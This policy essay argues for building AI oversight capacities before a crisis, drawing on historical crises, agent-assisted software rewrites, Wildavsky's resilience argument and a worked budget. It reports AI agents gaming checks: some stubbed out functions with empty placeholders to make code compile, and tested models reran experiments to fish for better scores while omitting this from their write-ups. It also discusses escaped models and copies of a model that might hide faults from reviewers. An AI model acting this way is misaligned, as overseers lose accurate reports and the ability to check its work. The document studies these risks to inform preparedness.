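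A "focusing event" could break the deadlock. Political scientists use the term for a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds public attention. After such a shock, leaders who had considered only the drawbacks of acting also see the harm in doing nothing. A few officials or experts temporarily gain authority, and people who could normally block a decision find it harder to do so. Then attention shifts, the old interests regroup or another crisis arrives, and the chance to act passes.

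Chernobyl is probably the best example. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding rules. But the IAEA had existed since 1957, and it had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators already had a place to meet and a draft of much of the text.

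COVID-19 did far more harm but led to far less agreement. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues find that much of the agreement's critical guidance is missing or non-binding. Governments had disputed where the virus came from and blamed each other, and the organisation had no enforcement powers.

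The paper uses such cases to identify four conditions for a lasting result: the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers, experts in the field already have standing, and a body already exists to coordinate them. The 2008 banking crisis met all four. WannaCry met enough of them inside Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre, opened only months earlier, had the expertise to coordinate the response. Britain then centralised its handling of cyber crises. Little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

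Wilkinson and colleagues drew four conditions from three crises they had chosen, so their theory was almost certain to fit. The condition about existing institutions is the most believable because it matches what happened to laboratories, trials and bank examiners in other emergencies. An escaped American model would meet the conditions poorly, since the harm might fall mainly on one country, whose government would know whom to blame.

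The paper concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch", so it recommends that governments have technical institutes, back-channels and draft agreements in place before a crisis.

Political will also cannot make up for a late start, because even if a disaster removes the wait for permission, construction still takes just as long. If a secure data centre takes three years to build and political support lasts six months, the government must use those months to pass laws and budgets that will outlast that support. It can do that, but the data centre will only be ready for a later crisis.

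The deadlock is also a weaker reason for delay than it seems, because it concerns binding international rules, and most oversight capacities do not need a treaty. Britain set up its evaluation team without waiting for a disaster, and an AI company can order a shielded building at any time.

### A small crisis before a large one

A capacity built too late for one crisis may be ready for the next. South Korea rewrote its rules on emergency tests after MERS in 2015 and used the new rules against COVID-19 less than five years later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Similarly, a modest AI failure might frighten people into building the oversight capacities needed for a worse one.

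The first serious failure can prepare people for a later crisis only if they can recover from it. They cannot recover from the theft of a model's weights, even if the thief does nothing with them for a year. Somebody with authority also has to treat the failure as a warning, although it is tempting to take it as proof that the system copes. Foam had broken off and hit the space shuttle on many flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem, before foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The lesson also has to fit the next crisis, and there has to be enough time to build what is missing before that crisis arrives.

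A hypothetical example shows how much has to go right if a government waits for a smaller incident before building oversight capacity. Suppose serious AI incidents happen at random, once a year on average, and one in ten is a catastrophe. The chance that a smaller incident comes first is 90%. If the government then immediately starts a three-year build, the chance that no catastrophe happens before it finishes is 74%. The plan therefore works 67% of the time (0.9 × 0.74). If officials ignore two small incidents and act on the third, it works 54% of the time. If three in ten incidents are catastrophes, even a government that acts on the first small one succeeds only 28% of the time. These figures assume that incidents do not become more frequent, which is optimistic because more AI agents are at work every month.

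The incidents of summer 2026 are an ongoing test of whether a crisis could supply what is missing. CNAS called the Hugging Face intrusion a warning shot. In the 20 weeks since, OpenAI has searched its old logs, UK AISI has tightened its test environment, Washington has obtained a voluntary accord and Australia has promised a law. Model weights are reportedly still protected at no better than SL3. Most of the responses so far are things an organisation can do by itself in a few weeks or months.

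### Eleven days instead of a year

The technical argument for building late rests on what AI agents have recently done with software. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and many other tools depend on it. It was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Memory management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The language Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

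*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved all of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One copy translated each piece, and two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. The first full draft did not run. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then fixed failing tests until none were left.

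Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Using the AI cost around $165,000 at list prices, and the new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner has a stake in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, but anyone can download the program and try it.

GitHub was more cautious when it rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The code went in through 128 separate changes, with human review, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie,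 2026) quotes the engineer, Stephen Toub, as writing that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

How much faster this is depends on which step counts as finishing the work. Sumner merged the new Bun on 14 May but was not yet confident enough to release it. Anthropic's coding tool began using it on 17 June, and the general release had still not happened by 8 July.

| Project | Estimate without agents | Time with agents | Speed-up |
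|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, until all tests passed | 1 year | 11 days | 33 times |
| Bun, until a major product used it | 1 year | 45 days | 8 times |
| GitHub's Copilot software | 1 to 2 years | 14.5 weeks | 4 to 7 times |

The estimates in the second column come from the people who did the work, and nobody can check them. Even the lowest speed-up would be remarkable.

Both projects had an unusual advantage: the old program defined what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not have to change. When Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He noticed and changed their instructions, and the tests would have exposed any placeholder that mattered. A team building a new way to detect an escaped model has no old version to compare it with.

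In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test at Epoch AI without that advantage. They asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method slowed training, and after a correction for this it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

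Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which gave them more chances to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out, so the researchers had to check everything. Two newer models did better, probably because they had already learned of the human method, but they did not fully match it either. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the 15% may soon be out of date. For now, it suggests that agents speed up work with a clear target much more than work where someone must first discover what would succeed.

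### The part that stays slow

A short formula shows how much such agents could help. Let B be the build time without them, s the share of B that nobody can speed up, and k the number of times faster the rest goes. Then

new build time = sB + (1 − s)B/k.

If a capacity takes 36 months to build, and AI agents can do half of that work ten times faster but cannot speed up the other half, the new build time is 18 + 1.8 = 19.8 months. Infinitely fast agents would save only another 1.8 months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made a similar argument about splitting a calculation among many processors. The table gives the new build time in months for a capacity that used to take 36.

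| Share that stays slow (s) | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| 0.9 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.5 |

Changing s, down a column, affects the result far more than changing k along most of the rows. A planner who wants to know whether AI will make up for a late start should therefore spend less time forecasting k and more time finding out what s consists of. Only steps in the longest chain count towards s. Checking the agents' work counts if people have to do it.

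The next table applies the formula with k = 10. Three of the build times come from experience or published estimates: RAND's minimum of five years for SL5, the roughly nine months before Britain's team first tested an unreleased model, and the sixteen months it took to set up confidential reporting in American aviation. The other two build times and every value of s are guesses, and readers who know the work better can replace them.

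| Capacity | B, in months | What stays slow | s | New build time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 protection for model weights | 60 | Construction, chip manufacture, vetting | 0.8 | 49 |
| Job logs and customer checks at cloud providers | 12 | Agreeing on definitions, waiting for customers' documents | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Confidential incident reporting | 16 | Negotiating legal protection for people who report | 0.8 | 13 |
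| Team that can test an unreleased model | 9 | Recruitment, clearances, agreements with companies | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| Rehearsed shutdown procedure | 24 | Agreement between agencies, training, drills | 0.7 | 17.5 |

AI agents would speed up logging the most because it is largely software. They could write the programs, convert each provider's records to a common format and read through the results. Relative to how long the work takes, they would save the least time on weight security. Agents might design the shielding and check the chip's circuits for flaws, but concrete would still need time to set and a factory would still need months to make the chips.

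Someone who expects more from AI could object that these values of s are too high, because agents can remove a slow step. If AI systems did most of an evaluation team's testing, the government would not have to recruit and clear thirty researchers first. Cutting s from 0.6 to 0.2 would shorten that team's build time to about two and a half months.

This is the best version of the technical argument, and it may well come true for some of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models scored 65% on average. A team with such help could be much smaller, but it would still need people who can recognise what the models get wrong or leave out. It would also need the companies' permission to test their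 models, or a law that allows testing without it.

### Less warning and less reliable help

AI agents that shorten build time can also shorten warning time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure, so officials may have less time and less clear evidence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic warned in June that AI systems able to design their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

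Suppose the capacity that takes 36 months to build would have had 24 months of warning, and is useful only if it is ready when the harm starts. Without agents, it comes a year late. With them, it takes 19.8 months and is ready in time, unless faster AI cuts the warning by more than about 18%. If the warning falls to eight months, the capacity comes almost a year late even with agents, nearly as late as without agents and with 24 months of warning.

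Some threats depend less on slow steps than the defences against them do. An attacker looking for software flaws does not have to wait for construction or a vote, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports signs that AI is already finding such flaws at scale. But a person making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and grow something, and AI agents that monitor networks and laboratory orders might give officials more warning than they have now.

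The crisis may also involve the AI systems that officials would turn to for help. In June, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Sumner had used an early version of the model to rewrite Bun. He had already finished, but a government halfway through building something urgent with the model would have had to stop or change tools.

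A model that remains available may not be trustworthy. If a copy of a company's newest model has escaped, officials would be unwise to let another copy write the software that searches for the first. Having the model check its own work, as Sumner did, gives weaker protection in that situation. Two reviewers who each independently miss 10% of faults together miss only 1%. But two copies of one model may miss the same faults, in which case the second adds nothing. If the model is hiding something, both copies may hide it.

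Officials could instead use an older model, or one from another company, and accept slower work. Judging by the formula, the delay would often be small. In the 36-month example, going from a tenfold to a threefold speedup adds about four months, because the slow half takes 18 months either way. But where nearly all the work is software, with s at 0.1, the same change more than doubles the build time, from 6.8 months to 14.4.

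A backup model also needs preparation. Somebody has to obtain it, run it on machines that the crisis will not affect, test whether it follows instructions, and get staff used to it. Sumner knew Bun thoroughly because he had written the first version, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. An official who first opened such a tool on the day of an escape would have neither that knowledge nor that time.

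## Choosing what to build when the crisis cannot be predicted

Anyone who prepares early has to choose what to build before knowing what will go wrong, and planners have a poor record of guessing. Britain planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. In the mid-2000s, American officials based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 imagined disasters, 12 of which involved terrorism. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* says that the Gulf War, Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September, the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival all surprised American military planners. If the next AI crisis is also a surprise, much of the money spent on preparation may go to the wrong things.

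### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general form of this objection. He compared two strategies for dealing with danger: anticipation, which means preventing harm, and resilience, which means coping with harm when it comes and learning from it. Anticipating well requires knowing what harm to expect, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) describes these demands as "often impossibly" large. Resilience requires much less foresight because it relies on "generalizable resources", such as knowledge, wealth, communication and capable organisations, which people can apply to problems they did not expect.

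Wildavsky also thought that anticipation could make people less safe. If regulators demand proof that a technology is harmless before anyone uses it, society loses its benefits, including any gains in safety, and the chance to learn from using it. He called this demand "trial without error". He preferred to let many people take small risks, so that others could copy what worked and avoid what did not. In *Searching for Safety*, he still accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

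According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could both predict a change and know what to do about it. The theft of model weights comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Nobody knows when it might happen, but the target is obvious and security engineers know many of the remedies. An AI system that resists control in a new way meets neither condition.

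Short objects that recovery may be impossible once damage passes some threshold, and that the people who suffer from an error are often not those who gained from the experiment. Wildavsky had made the first point a decade before his book. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". Australia could recover from the Medicare breach and learn from it, but learning from a theft of model weights would not let a developer get them back.

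Wildavsky's argument therefore counts against preparing for one particular event much more than against preparing at all. Experienced investigators of AI incidents and a telephone line that officials use every week are both generalizable resources, which, as he said himself, people have to accumulate beforehand. Martin Katzman's 1988 review of *Searching for Safety* similarly concludes that good risk management requires both anticipation and resilience, and that for unfamiliar technologies a general ability to respond to emergencies may be the better choice.

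### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call for a broad portfolio of defences and describe resilience as "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controls on a few developers can be enough.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan propose instead using AI to test the security of hospitals, schools and power grids, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. Restricting access to dangerous models, by contrast, depends on a single chokepoint that one cheaper training method could remove.

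Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Programmers have long had free tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Those sites were soon running again, so the precedent is weaker for irreversible harm.

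The claim of neglect needs some qualification. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). That is 2,500 times the annual budget of the American AI testing centre. But the money must be spent well before it protects places such as hospitals. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI risks and how well it could cope and adapt, which could help show whether such spending works.

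Resilience also takes time to build. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards for AI in power, water and transport put in place now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They also expect AI to displace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. A water company that dismisses the operators who can run its pumps by hand cannot replace their experience in the week its AI controller fails.

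Resilience also does not remove the need for oversight. A well-defended hospital might survive an attack by an escaped model, but somebody would still have to find the model and stop it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development and access.

### Planning for functions instead of events

Military planners prepare without a forecast by using capability-based planning, which means looking for abilities that would be useful in many different situations. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) set out this method for the US armed forces. Davis's definition, as quoted in the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), includes "an economic framework that necessitates choice". A budget is needed because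 a planner who imagines enough disasters will otherwise ask for everything.

Mengesha and colleagues apply this method to AI. They contrast it with Britain's national risk assessment, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Some capacities take longer than that to build. If top-level protection for model weights takes five years, a threat could enter the assessment three years too late to build the defence in time.

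The researchers begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, they choose three questions, each with two possible answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The answers give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario that fits each one, however unlikely it seems. If several fit, they take the most severe. This makes it harder to fill the list with similar scenarios, although choosing the questions still requires judgment.

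Raters then judge each capability, such as cutting off the computers an AI system runs on, against each scenario.

| Rating | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does this scenario create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
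| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 to 3 |

Mengesha and colleagues keep these ratings separate. A government chooses a decision rule and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability passes. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes if it is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. Under the "worst-case" rule, only scenarios that threaten human existence count, and a capability passes if it is both necessary and reasonably effective. A government that changes its priorities can apply a new rule to the same ratings.

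In the pilot, coordination was useful in almost every scenario but rarely enough to decide the outcome. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that admitted only capabilities with the highest effectiveness score, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system passed in 32%.

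The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all require the same minimum effectiveness score. The ranking changed most under the one rule that raised that minimum.

The pilot also covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on the list. Nearly all of those 13 needed preparation, but the other 52 might differ. The need for preparation also varied with the kind of crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what an unprepared government could supply was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more.

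Part of Wildavsky's objection still holds. Planners no longer have to predict which crisis will come, but they still have to judge whether a remedy would work. Mengesha and colleagues concede that where no state has ever acted, such ratings are "informed guesses". Their scenarios can include only what somebody thought of. Bias also remains when all scenarios are treated equally, because adding three more cyberattacks to the list would make cyber defences look more valuable. Someone also has to revise the list. The American list from the mid-2000s still influenced plans long after the threats had changed.

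Air & Space Forces Magazine recommends combining planning for threats with planning for capabilities. This approach suits AI because a government can design protection for model weights around foreign spies it already knows about, and train investigators to handle events it cannot predict.

### The price of keeping a capacity ready

Even a capacity that would help in every scenario may cost too much to keep. In 2006 California began a programme of more than $200 million for mobile hospitals and emergency medical supplies, including 2,400 ventilators. In 2011 the state was short of money and stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. By the time COVID-19 arrived, it no longer had the hospitals. Nine years of upkeep would have cost about $52 million, roughly a quarter of the programme's original cost.

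Politicians have a reason to make such cuts. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated in 2009 that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, yet they found that American voters rewarded a president's party for spending on relief and not for spending on preparedness. AI oversight has an additional problem, because the public may never learn of its successes, such as when a security team stops an attempted theft of model weights.

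Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that resilience is also neglected because it requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to work together for years, which the US government does badly. A president can order a restriction on an AI company immediately, without their cooperation.

Neglect is especially harmful if people keep relying on the capacity. Evaluations go out of date as models improve, but a minister may remember only that the country has an evaluation team. A company might release a riskier model because it believes the government could shut the model down, even though nobody has tried the shutdown procedure for two years. The country could then be worse off than if it had never had a plan, because without one everyone would have been more careful.

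A safety measure can also cause an accident directly. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, and part of the fuel melted. The metal came from a part that the designers had added late, as a safety measure. An AI shutdown system could similarly cause harm if a hacker used it to switch off a hospital's computers.

Officials may misuse a standing capacity, as governments have misused emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each new technology will bring more demands for control, until the government has permanently expanded its power over what people may build and publish. The danger varies between capacities. A corrupt official could do far more damage with the power to shut down data centres than with a list of retired engineers willing to help.

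Preparing only the slow parts reduces several of these costs. Suppose a government wants 40 people available to investigate an AI emergency, at $250,000 each a year. A full-time team would cost $10 million. A core of eight would cost $2 million, and paying 32 reservists for two weeks of training a year would add about $0.3 million. The government would complete the slow work of finding, vetting and training all 40 people for less than a quarter of the price. The reservists would need perhaps two days to arrive. Some might work for companies involved in the crisis, so the government would need substitutes.

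This approach also helps with unpredictability, because the slow parts are often the most general. Vetted staff, trusted contacts and a legal right to see a company's records would be useful in many kinds of crisis. Parts specific to one event, such as a test for one dangerous skill or an order to one data centre, are often quicker to produce and can wait until officials know what has happened. One exception is the special chips for protecting model weights, which are slow to develop but have a narrow purpose, so a company that orders them is betting on a particular threat.

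Partial preparation does less to prevent false reassurance, since people more easily forget a capacity that is rarely used. Regular drills would help, as would giving the core team ordinary incidents to investigate between crises.

### A worked budget

Suppose a government has $20 million to spend over the next five years and three projects it could fund. It has written ten crisis scenarios, seven serious and three catastrophic. It expects to have at most six months to build anything after a warning. All the numbers below are invented.

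| | Reserve of trained responders | Searchable records of chip rentals | Rehearsed shutdown of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time | 12 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Serious scenarios in which it helps (of 7) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Catastrophic scenarios in which it helps (of 3) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Potential for misuse (1 to 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost over five years | $8 million | $7 million | $10 million |
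| Part of the cost that is upkeep | $6 million | $3 million | $5 million |

Each of the three takes more than six months to build, so the government cannot wait for the warning before starting any of them. Together they would cost $25 million, so the government can afford any two but not all three. The shutdown would not help in any of the serious scenarios because it would do more harm than the crisis itself.

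Let *w* be the number of serious scenarios that count as much as one catastrophic scenario. A simple score is then

score = serious scenarios helped + *w* × catastrophic scenarios helped − potential for misuse.

| | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Rental records | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 6 | 12 |

A planner who treats all scenarios alike ranks the shutdown last and buys the responders and the records. One who cares most about catastrophes, with *w* at 5, ranks the shutdown first and buys the shutdown and the responders. The shutdown ranks above the records once *w* passes 2.5, and above the responders once it passes 4.5. The responders are in the best pair at all three values of *w*, so they are the safest purchase for a government whose members disagree about *w*.

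Choosing *w* requires some of the prediction the method was meant to avoid. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a serious crisis but one-twentieth as likely, *w* is 5. Nobody knows these figures well, but to choose between the two pairs, the planner only has to decide whether *w* is above or below 2.5, which is easier than estimating it.

With a very high *w*, one imagined disaster would determine the whole budget. Wildavsky distrusted this kind of reasoning. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* quotes him describing anticipation as a strategy "based on a fear of regret". A planner who distrusts the government can also give misuse more weight. If each point for misuse counts three times as much and *w* stays at 5, the scores become 9 for the responders, 3 for the records and 6 for the shutdown, so the responders rank first again.

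Upkeep could also change the decision. A government that expects its successor to cut the budget might prefer the rental records, because upkeep is less than half of their cost and a legal duty on cloud providers would continue without new money. If it buys the shutdown at all, it should start on that first, since the shutdown takes twice as long as anything else on the list.

Adding up the scores assumes that each capacity works without the others. Suppose instead that officials need the rental records to know which data centres to close. Without the records, the shutdown prevents nothing and can still be misused, so its score falls to −3. With *w* at 5, the responders and the shutdown together score only 8. The records and the shutdown score 19, just ahead of the responders and the records at 18.

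The government might avoid this choice by splitting the records into parts that are slow to build and parts that are quick to build. Buying the responders and the shutdown leaves $2 million. If that is enough to make providers check their customers and keep logs, engineers could write the search software after a warning, and the government would have the information it needs for the shutdown.
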